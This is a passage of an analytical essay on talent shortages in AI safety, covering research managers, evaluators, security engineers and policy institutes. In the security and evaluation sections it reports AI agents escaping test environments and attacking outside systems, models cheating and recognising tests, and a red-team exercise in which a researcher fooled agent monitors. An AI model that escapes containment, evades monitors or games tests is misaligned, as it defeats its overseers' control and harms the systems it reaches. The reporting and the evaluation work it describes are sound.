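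The supply of juniors is still growing. MATS (2026) held its first autumn program this year as part of a move to three fellowships a year. Unless the number of senior researchers grows as fast, more fellows will compete for each supervised job. The autumn program also has a new track for people who want to found organizations or build up the field. This could ease the problem if the new organizations bring in supervisors from outside the field rather than hiring those already in it.

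### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

A shortage of researchers also means different things for Iterators, who run experiments, Connectors, who set new research directions, and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. yams and colleagues describe Iterators as working in short cycles, with each result quickly leading to the next experiment. Most Connectors can run experiments too, but they choose them based on their own ideas about the problem.

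Experienced people often fit more than one description. For example, yams and colleagues list Chris Olah as an Iterator, although he leads research on Anthropic's interpretability team and so presumably sets much of its direction.

In 2024, employers' priorities depended on what kind of organization they ran and how large it was.

| Employer | Wanted first | Wanted second |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
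| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

AI companies wanted to run many experiments but had too few people to run them. The smallest organizations were short of money, and their founders could usually manage a handful of people themselves. As organizations approached about twenty staff, they began to need someone whose main job was managing people, projects or research. The independent research row reflects the views of funders, who thought they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within existing lines of research. University researchers also wanted Iterators most, although they valued Connectors more than AI companies or small organizations did.

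The types also differ in how hard they are to hire from outside the field. Organizations often hire Amplifiers who have little experience of AI safety, because management skills transfer well. A good experimenter from another field may need six months or more of extra training. yams and colleagues considered Connectors nearly impossible to hire from outside, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a lot of time working on it with others.

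Too few Amplifiers were entering the field to meet demand, even though, on these facts, they should have been the easiest to hire. 80,000 Hours offers a likely reason: people drawn to AI safety generally want to do research themselves. A manager from another industry may never have considered the field, and may need to know some of the research before an employer will hire them.

By contrast, many applicants to MATS and similar programs hoped to be connectors, who set new research directions, but few employers wanted to hire them. One interviewee, asked whether the organization could use another person with big ideas, replied that the ideas "would have to be really good." Most employers would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas.

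### How automation is changing demand

At the end of 2025, employers still strongly preferred Iterators, even though most technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS later commented that AI companies admitted AI would largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. The companies were already looking for Iterators who also had some of a Connector's abilities, or at least exceptional research taste (judgment about which experiments are worth running).

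An inexperienced person with big ideas should be careful about taking encouragement from this forecast. If experiments become easy to run, a good idea is worth more because someone can test it quickly, but a poor idea is not. The field also already had more inexperienced Connectors than employers wanted in 2024. If the forecast is right, the people who benefit will be those with proven judgment, which they may well have acquired through years of running experiments. Beginners will find this hard to act on because AI is taking over the work that used to teach judgment.

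MATS's interviewees said AI is already changing engineering. Some teams at AI companies had "completely changed" their processes in three years and were moving toward AI agents that build whole features of a program. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they could recognize and fix badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted the AI's code, which others later had to rewrite. Organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors who mainly carry out technical work.

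The effect on beginners depends on how AI changes what senior researchers can do with their time. In the earlier example, an hour spent guiding a beginner produced 0.2 units of research (1 divided by 5), and an hour spent guiding an independent candidate produced 0.6 (1.2 divided by 2). Suppose the senior researcher could produce 0.4 units an hour by directing AI agents instead. The independent candidate would still be worth hiring, but the beginner would not be worth hiring at any salary unless the employer also valued the beginner's later work.

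But AI tools might also help beginners solve more problems alone. If they cut the guidance a beginner needs from five hours to two, an hour of guidance would produce 0.5 units, and the beginner would again be worth hiring. Comments about junior engineers from MATS's interviewees suggest the first case, since code that nobody has checked properly takes up more of senior people's time, though better tools and training could change that.

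Others expect a similar shift toward senior staff. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating the technical side of alignment research, while people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones matter. He concludes that funders should stop paying for the capacity to run experiments. Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs*, which covers AI research in general, predicts that growth in senior employees' impact will outpace what adding junior staff could achieve.

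Africa's conclusion is stronger than his evidence allows. He wrote in March 2026 that AI was unlikely to take over the judgment involved within 18 months, so his forecast ends in September 2027. Someone starting a four-year doctorate now would finish three years after that. If AI learns to judge research directions by then, Connectors will lose the protection that Iterators are losing. If cheaper experiments lead employers to run many more, they might also need more people to run and check the work, even with each person doing more.

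The evidence from 2026 does not show whether automation has already reduced junior research hiring. AIS Hiring Snapshot found few openings for beginners in June, which automation could explain, but a count from a single day cannot show a fall. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that AI has been shifting demand toward senior people, but it bases this largely on the MATS interviews, so it adds little independent support. To find out, someone would have to count how many juniors the same employers hired in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

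The Google DeepMind team that works on the risks of more advanced AI has changed how it chooses people. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertises several roles on the team, some of which depend more on engineering skill than on research experience. Candidates may use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects most people who choose not to use them to fail. It mostly wants to know how productive someone will be with strong agents. A beginner who is very good with such tools might therefore do better than a few years ago, when interviews tested what people could do alone. The advertisement doesn't specify how many of the hires would be juniors.

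Farquhar and Shah also expect the team to spend an increasing share of its effort putting its research into practice. Elsewhere, outsiders have struggled to get jobs doing this. MATS found that AI companies fill them mostly with their own engineers, because a safety measure has to work inside a large commercial system without making the product worse at other tasks. People can't learn to do this outside such a company, and it usually takes years of software experience. Google DeepMind may recruit differently, but a company's safety work can grow without a similar increase in openings for fellows.

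### What a research manager is worth

Managers could allow an organization to supervise more beginners without training more senior researchers. Suppose a beginner needs five hours of supervision a week, of which three go on planning, checking progress and solving practical problems, and only two require a senior researcher's scientific judgment. Without a manager, two senior researchers who each have ten hours a week for supervision can guide four beginners. If a manager takes over the three hours, the same two researchers can guide ten, so the employer has room for six more people. The manager would spend 30 hours a week with the ten beginners.

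These numbers are invented, but the result falls within yams's range of five to ten extra Iterators per manager. Crediting the manager with about half of those Iterators' output, yams estimates that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. That estimate also depends on whether the employer can find those Iterators.

The halving splits credit between the manager and the team. If nobody would have hired the team otherwise, and its members would have done nothing useful elsewhere, the manager adds the work of all five to ten people. If they would have been half as useful in other jobs, the manager adds half of that, which matches yams's figure. The second assumption seems more realistic for people good enough to be hired, so half is a reasonable starting point.

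The table's estimate is for a manager who can supervise eight hires, and it counts half of their output. The value falls quickly if the employer finds fewer people to hire or would have filled the manager's post anyway.

| What happens in this case | Value of accepting the job, in employees |
|---|---|
| The post would stay empty, and the employer finds all eight hires | 4 |
| The post would stay empty, but the employer finds only three hires | 1.5 |
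| The runner-up would have taken the post and managed 80% as well | 0.8 |
| The employer would have promoted one of its researchers, who manages equally well | 1 |

In the third row, the runner-up would have been worth 3.2, so the better manager adds only 0.8. In the last row, the team does equally well under either manager, so the outsider contributes by freeing a researcher to continue doing research. This case may be common, since yams noted that many organizations hire managers from within.

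Even 0.8 may be more than the same person would add as a researcher. If a field has plenty of good junior applicants and the next one would do 90% as well, taking a research job adds only 0.1. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026) says a research manager probably has more impact than a researcher because the field lacks managers, but that this depends on how replaceable the person is in each role.

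The number of Iterators an organization can add also depends on its managers. One commenter on the 2024 report suggested that if a hundred people already worked on a topic, further Iterators would find most of the easy projects taken. yams replied that there was a huge backlog of experiments, and that each line of research could probably absorb more than a hundred Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money. yams thought a team of five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector working on interpretability would achieve more than thirty Iterators would. This is one informed person's guess, made before AI agents began to run many of the experiments.

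Anthropic's interpretability team, which objected that managers were its most important hire, was growing. Olah, Carter and colleagues estimated in *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) that perhaps 50 people worked full-time on mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on their own team. The team had hired ten people in 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially, so it already faced the problems that yams and colleagues found in organizations of about twenty.

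The team member who objected to the ranking was quoting these hiring plans, according to which management capacity was likely to limit the team's growth. The post had been hard to fill because the team wanted someone with research or engineering experience who was good with people and projects and enthusiastic about its research. Anthropic explained in a job advertisement, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, that its larger teams needed engineering, research, project management and people management, and that one person couldn't lead all four for long, so it paired each technical lead with a team manager.

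yams's reply, that a team can need many more Iterators while gaining more from each manager, resolves most of the disagreement. yams also predicted that if the lack of managers became severe enough, Anthropic would make the job's requirements less demanding, and pointed to Google DeepMind, which had already separated the people who manage staff from those who lead research.

Two years later, according to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, the team had no open positions for research managers but was actively hiring research engineers and scientists. A job site's copy of the notice is dated April 1, 2026. Research manager candidates still need at least two to five years of experience managing highly technical teams and a background in machine learning or something similar. The advertised salary is $340,000 to $425,000.

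Anthropic may have found good managers, promoted its own researchers or changed its plans; the notice gives no reason. Someone who read in 2024 that managers were the team's most important hire and spent two years preparing for the job would have been ready just as the openings disappeared. A few hires can end one employer's shortage of managers, because each manager serves a whole team, but a shortage of Iterators lasts longer if the employer wants fifty of them.

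Across the field, the shortage of managers seems to have lasted longer. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours called research management a substantial bottleneck, and MATS is recruiting research managers this autumn to start in January 2027. These two signs of a shortage are not independent, because 80,000 Hours wrote its article after speaking to Ryan Kidd of MATS, though it says other leaders had told it similar things. MATS also employs many research managers, so it may notice a shortage more than other employers do.

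In *About my Job*, a senior research manager at MATS describes meeting each fellow for about half an hour a week to discuss results, plan experiments, look for weaknesses in proposals and prepare for meetings with the fellow's mentor. The mentor provides most of the scientific direction. Anthropic's managers also work alongside a research lead, but they run a permanent team and are responsible for hiring and for its members' performance and careers.

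MATS accepts a wider range of backgrounds. Its *Research Manager* (2026) asks for two to five years of experience in project management, people management, technical research, governance, mentoring or similar work. This fits 80,000 Hours' view that a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Someone who has managed projects in another industry could plausibly apply to MATS now, but would probably need experience leading technical teams before Anthropic considered them.

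Researchers considering a move into management have to weigh the research they would give up. Some interviewees at growing organizations told yams and colleagues that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, and that their management posts depended more on compromise than on research vision. A good researcher can therefore be a poor manager, and neither the researcher nor the employer may know in advance. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* suggests a temporary post as a research manager, after which the person can return to research or stay in management.

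## Security engineers and model evaluators

AI safety employers also report trouble finding security engineers and model evaluators, technical workers who are not mainly researchers. Security engineers protect an AI company's models and computers. Model evaluators test what the models can do, often from outside the company. The two jobs overlap because evaluators have to test a dangerous model somewhere it cannot escape from.

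### What the work involves

A security engineer at an AI company mainly protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that in the spring, to protect the weights, the company's staff cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to them, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

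A bank's security team would recognize all of this, but it would be less used to guarding something that might break out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during tests. Those models had not needed to escape, because someone had left internet access open in an outside evaluator's test environment.

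The best-known evaluator is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* lists the abilities METR tests for, including completing long software tasks, exploiting security flaws, acquiring resources and undermining the tests themselves. For a risk report in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

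Part of that study was close to ordinary security work. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Companies already hire security engineers to try to break into their systems, though usually to imitate a human intruder.

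### What security experience leaves out

Anthropic's new rules for outside evaluators indicate how much a security engineer would have to learn. Some are standard practice, such as running tests without internet access, keeping passwords outside the test environment and checking the configuration every time. Others depend on how AI models behave. For example, evaluators must confirm that a task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for other ways to finish it, including some outside the permitted area.

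Evaluators should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment. In the July cases, Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real. An engineer who had only defended networks against people would have little reason to worry about how such limits are worded.

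Some of the knowledge concerns how models are trained. Models learn partly by trial and error on practice tasks, and faulty tasks can reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with this kind of fault. In simulations, the model was inclined to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. So someone who knows machine learning better than networks, and who can find and fix faulty training tasks, may prevent some of the break-ins that a security engineer would otherwise have to contain.

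Evaluators also face models that cheat more and increasingly recognize when they are being tested, as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A good test result is then weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Designing a test that is still informative is a research problem, and years of protecting company networks probably don't help much with it.

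A METR advertisement for research scientists, from 2024 or earlier, listed cybersecurity only as a bonus. This suggests METR was then looking for researchers who might also know some security. A security engineer with no research experience may be better placed to join a company's own security team. Until recently, there was little formal training for either move. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programs for AI security in spring 2026. By November, Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, listed an AI Security Bootcamp and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

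### METR's shortage of people

In the summer of 2026, Barnes told Business Insider that METR is short of people, not money. She would ideally make the team many times larger and can raise the money to do it, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people. METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

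The claim about money is convincing. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) puts METR's new funding commitments at around $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. Even if all 35 employees earned the highest advertised salary, the commitments would cover four years of salaries, at about $17.6 million a year. AI companies also give METR free computing credits.

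The claim about people is harder to interpret. In its report to supporters on March to June 2026, METR mentions "strong interest from candidates" and describes hiring researchers out of top doctoral programs, giving contractors permanent jobs and finding an experienced chief operating officer. METR has reason to sound positive when thanking donors, but the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. It may get plenty of applications but few good enough, or it may be able to train only a few newcomers at a time.

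METR has grown slowly compared with what Barnes wants. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit in April, about three months before the Business Insider interview. If it kept adding five people a quarter, growing from 35 to 175 would take seven years. Both headcounts are rounded, and METR may have sped up since, but CNBC still reported fewer than 50 full-time staff in October.

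Pay has risen, as it would in a shortage. The old advertisement offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, from early 2026, offered $250,000 to $450,000, and by August the highest advertised figure was $503,000, 38% above the old maximum. This is moderate evidence of a shortage at best, because the $503,000 may be for a different job and METR may only be keeping up with what AI companies pay.

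Many of the people METR wants may already work at those companies. METR pays about as much as the companies do but offers no shares, which can be worth a great deal. Its president, Chris Painter, thinks more company employees might join if there were clear regulation. If he is right, METR's shortage is partly a shortage of people willing to leave those companies, and someone with the skills who doesn't mind giving up shares could be unusually valuable to it. The field gains less if METR hires that person away from another AI safety organization.

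More staff would not remove all the limits on METR and other evaluators. Some testers told Axios that companies now give them days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage, and doubling a team that has already reached the cap would not double its testing. Chan thinks these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

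Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten would cost as much as employing one or two of METR's best-paid staff for a year. Smaller evaluators probably can't afford that, though METR may be able to.

A shortage of evaluators doesn't prove that evaluation is valuable, either. The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation, which the AI safety community treats as a flagship project, ended up helping the AI companies. For instance, a company could use a respectable outside test to reassure officials who might otherwise have regulated it. Whether that happens depends on what evaluators may publish and whether anyone acts on it. Candidates should ask about both before joining, because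 they can't infer either from an organization's difficulty in hiring.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

When Anthropic suddenly needed more security workers, it reassigned existing staff. It redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers into safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. The effort began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. However, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it at the start of September as something the company was doing after the July break-ins.

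Anthropic says it acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Mythos, its newest model at the time, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its usual controls, and it was quickly adding new computing infrastructure. The company left product features unfinished to do this, so the need was presumably serious.

The transfer is much weaker evidence of a shortage. No employer can recruit 150 people in a few weeks, so Anthropic would have had to move staff even if good security engineers were plentiful. It also didn't say how many of the 150 worked on security rather than reliability or privacy.

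The transfer suggests that part of the work doesn't require a security specialist. A product engineer can probably shut down old systems or restrict a program's access once a security engineer has explained what to do. The shortage may be of specialists who can direct such a group, and each of them, like a research manager, may add much more than one person's work.

The work was also temporary. If all 150 stayed for three months, they did about 38 person-years of work, but the company did not need 150 more security staff afterwards.

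Permanent demand continued alongside it. Nearly half of AI companies' postings on the 80,000 Hours board asked for security skills, and Anthropic has said it has been redoubling its efforts since July. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July. But their job was to stop people from using Claude for weapons, cybercrime or fraud. An explosives expert might suit one of those posts but be no use for protecting model weights.

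More security engineers at Anthropic might not have prevented the July cases. The company says its internal security did not contribute to them, and that its spring effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outsiders ran. The mistake happened at a third-party evaluator, where another careful engineer might have done more good than at Anthropic. This is only one incident, but a candidate who compares employers by number of vacancies would miss the evaluator.

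### Embedded evaluators and auditors

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators are supposed to have access similar to an employee's, so they could follow a model through training and question the people who build it, instead of testing the finished product for a few days.

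Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined. If half of that went to staff who cost $400,000 each (both assumptions are invented), it would pay for 500 people.

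The existing evaluators are much smaller. METR has fewer than 50 staff, and Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, has grown from eight to roughly 30 this year. There seems to be no good estimate of the field's total staff. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluators are "not robust enough right now."

OpenAI's program has started on a much smaller scale. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will send six people for four months, and Transluce's first engagement will last six weeks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team will therefore do about two person-years of work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety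 researchers think the program falls far short of Altman's promise. Job seekers should probably wait for signed contracts before counting on a pledge to create jobs.

Laws may provide steadier demand. In September, California's governor signed two bills. One sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps. The FRONTIER Act, which two U.S. representatives introduced in July, would also provide for independent verification organizations. The White House accord of late September encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary.

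The number of jobs these measures create will depend mostly on how thorough the checks are. Suppose ten AI developers each need one audit a year.

| Type of audit | People per developer | Time per year | Full-time auditors for ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review of documents | 3 | 1 month | 2.5 |
| An engagement as large as Apollo's | 6 | 4 months | 20 |
| A permanent team inside the company | 10 | 12 months | 100 |

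The size of Apollo's engagement is the only real figure in the table. The table suggests that a law requiring annual audits could create anywhere from almost no jobs to more than twice as many as METR has now. The law's wording on access and frequency therefore matters more to a job seeker than whether it passed. Jobs reviewing documents would also suit different people, perhaps accountants or compliance officers, and the larger accounting and consulting firms could fill many of these jobs from their own staff.

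A lack of funding may limit some of these organizations, though it doesn't limit METR. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem is who will pay for the work. An evaluator that depends on fees from AI companies risks losing that income if it publishes an unwelcome report. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

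Concern about independence could also reduce the number of people eligible to work as evaluators. In September, more than 100 researchers signed a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Someone who hopes to move back and forth between an evaluator and an AI company may want to check those rules before accepting either job.

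### If AI does the security work

AI systems have become good at cyber work, so they may replace some of the people companies now want to hire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* raises this doubt about new training programs for AI security, because their value depends on what happens to security jobs now that models such as Mythos exist. The review calls for a good forecast of those jobs but doesn't offer one.

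Companies are already handing parts of the job to AI. Anthropic uses its models to search for weaknesses in its own test environments. It has also built an automatic monitor that blocks a suspicious action during a test, stops the task and alerts a person. METR found that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as it is in finding security flaws.

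The counterargument is that attackers have the same tools. A company must also guard against its own AI agents, and each stronger model is a more attractive target for thieves. The number of security staff it needs depends on whether this extra work grows faster than each person's output. For example, if AI makes everyone on a security staff of 100 five times as productive, the company needs to hire more people only if the work grows more than fivefold.

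| Growth in the amount of security work | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 60 |
| 5 times | 100 |
| 10 times | 200 |

Nobody knows which row is closest. In spring 2026, the work seems to have been growing faster than output at Anthropic. Its automated systems flagged faulty training tasks, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems began to arise faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms. Better monitors might reduce this work later, but at the time automation was giving people more to check.

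In a longer-term forecast reported by Segye Ilbo, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of information security analysts to grow by 21% between 2025 and 2035, or just under 2% a year. The forecast covers all employers, including banks and hospitals, so it is weak evidence about AI companies, and an official ten-year projection could easily fail to account for a sudden change in what AI can do. It is a reason not to assume that security jobs are about to disappear, but it offers little support for starting a long degree.

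People with several years of security experience are in a much better position than beginners. They could learn the necessary AI and be useful while demand is still high, and if AI later takes over part of the job, they will have lost little. For a beginner who needs four years of training, the payoff depends on the state of the field in 2030 or later. In METR's tests, agents were much weaker at strategic judgment and at predicting what an opponent would do, so beginners might benefit more from practicing those skills than from practicing the routine search for flaws. But METR tested models from early 2026, and newer ones may have improved at both.

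## Policy staff and government institutes

Governments, think tanks and advocacy groups say they have trouble finding policy staff. A government that wants AI companies audited needs officials who can write the rules and understand the results. Think tanks and advocacy groups need people those officials will listen to.

### The people employers want

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports high demand for two kinds of people. The first understands both the technology and policy. Such a person might read a company's test of whether its model helps people make weapons, then draft a rule on which tests companies must run. The second is an experienced political operator who knows which officials will decide a question, when to approach them and what compromise they would accept.

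The public evidence for this is thin. The review relies on unpublished data, so outsiders can't see which employers asked for these people. The fullest public account that its author found, a 2023 post by Sam Clarke, suggested that employers mainly needed researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda. Employers may have since moved from wanting ideas to wanting people who can carry them out, or the two sources may cover different employers. The review's author is less sure about policy work than about any other part of the field.

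The few governance employers that MATS interviewed likewise said that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Candidates can learn much of that from books, but it is harder to learn when to raise a proposal, how to work with both parties and how to get a decision through a bureaucracy. Interviewees also wanted people who can accept partial wins, which may frustrate researchers who care about getting the answer exactly right.

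Another way to get people who understand both AI and government is to teach AI to civil servants. A course developed by a trainer named Wallich and a colleague at the UK's AI Security Institute has reached more than 400 of them, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. If one in twenty later worked mainly on AI (a hypothetical share), the government would gain about 20 people with both kinds of knowledge without hiring anyone.

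### How much experience is enough

The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours in 2025 thought that one to three years of general policy experience was plenty for someone entering an AI policy role. MATS found that the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. These findings are mostly compatible because they concern the length and the type of experience respectively, so two years in a legislator's office would satisfy both.

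The views of 80,000 Hours and MATS's interviewees conflict for people who have never worked in government. 80,000 Hours counts reading, building relationships, legal work and contributing to public consultations as policy experience. MATS's interviewees thought that people could not learn much of what matters through reading alone.

| Background | Enough experience, on 80,000 Hours' account? | Fills the gap MATS found? | Experienced political operator? |
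|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of reading and answering consultations | Probably | No | No |
| Two years in a legislator's office, working on technology | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ten years as a senior official, no knowledge of AI | Yes, but needs to learn about AI | Partly | Yes |

If one to three years is enough, it is odd that people with policy experience were among the hardest for the same leaders to find. The field has roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a guess of several hundred people finishing them each year. Perhaps too many fellows spend their time writing papers. MATS's interviewees thought that working in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank was far more useful than a policy project in isolation. People with government experience may also never have heard of AI safety employers. In either case, someone with two fellowship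 offers should probably favor the one that places them in a government office.

### Who can take the jobs

Even people with the right skills may be unable to take a policy job. US policy work usually requires living in Washington or spending a lot of time there, and EU policy work usually requires living in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy.

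Someone who meets all these conditions is harder to replace than their skills alone would suggest, because each condition can shrink the pool of candidates. Suppose 200 people have the skills for a post in Washington. If half would live there, 60% of those are citizens, and half of the citizens could get a clearance, 30 remain. These shares are invented, and the real number would probably be larger, since people willing to live in Washington are more likely than others to be citizens.

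Clearances also take time. In September 2026, about 250 prospective hires at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If each waited six months (an invented figure), CISA would lose 125 person-years of work. CISA is rebuilding after staff cuts last year, so its queue may be unusual. But an agency in this position has already found the people it wants to hire, and training more candidates would only make the queue longer. The wait also delays an applicant's start, which matters most to someone who expects the important decisions to come soon.

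### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Policy and operations staff must meet civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite permission to stay in the UK. Some roles also require security vetting, for which applicants usually need at least two years of recent UK residence, or at least ten for the highest level.

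An American engineer could therefore move to London for a technical job that needs no vetting, but an American policy analyst who had just arrived would usually be ineligible. A Canadian analyst could apply, because Canada is in the Commonwealth, but might have to wait two years for a job that requires vetting.

AISI also pays technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of their base salary. It doesn't advertise an equivalent for policy staff, which suggests it has less room to raise their pay. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to each employee's pension, so a comparison with a company job should include pensions as well as salary.

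Lack of money is probably not AISI's main problem. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. If AISI spent that over three years, and half of it went to staff who cost £150,000 each (all three numbers are invented), it could employ about 130 more people.

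AISI would have to compete for staff with other new public bodies. The same Budget provided £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announced £165 million for work on biological threats. An evaluator who specializes in cyberattacks or biology might be as well suited to one of the others as to AISI. If AISI reports more trouble hiring in 2027, part of the reason may be that the government is funding several employers at once.

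AISI's careers page gives no figures for staff, vacancies or departures. It describes Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, but doesn't give their reasons for leaving or where they went. Losing such senior people could make it harder for AISI to attract and supervise researchers, but two departures don't show that AISI is generally losing staff to AI companies.

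Some staff have reportedly taken sick leave because of stress. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, attributes the stress to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and to fear of what the models can do. A former employee said that believing you work on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. According to another summary, Babel's *FT*, recent advances especially worried specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry.

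The two summaries repeat claims from the same anonymous sources and don't give an exact number, so they can't show whether stress is more common at AISI than elsewhere. If the schedule is the cause, hiring more testers might help, although overworked colleagues would have to train them. Applicants could reasonably ask how long a typical test lasts and what happens when a company moves its release date.

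### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US has a smaller equivalent in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed in the fall of 2026 after Trump adopted the term "super intelligence." In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's top science and technology official, told a House committee that the government struggles to recruit, especially testers, who could easily earn more at a company. He wanted skilled people to come for "tours of duty," according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

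This is one of the few public statements by a senior official about hiring for AI safety. Kratsios gave no numbers, and he was explaining why CAISI should have more money, so his statement is better evidence that pay is a problem than of the size of the shortage. A tour of duty could suit someone who can afford a few years of lower pay. It would also give them the direct government experience that MATS's interviewees found lacking.

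CAISI does not seem to publish a headcount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The funding estimates differ mainly because Transformer includes a loan that raises CAISI's funding this year from $10 million to about $15 million. Both imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

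A good candidate might hesitate for reasons besides pay. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that it did so after realizing he had previously worked for Anthropic. His successor left after three months. By November, CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Researchers who can't publish have less influence and less to show future employers.

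Transformer suggests that establishing CAISI in law would make it more stable and might attract more people. CAISI has kept some very good staff so far. In July, they included Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety and the former head of model alignment at OpenAI. The instability may therefore discourage new applicants more than it drives out current staff, though nobody has published figures on either.

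### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers than either institute. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate companies that provide general-purpose AI models, order them to fix problems and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

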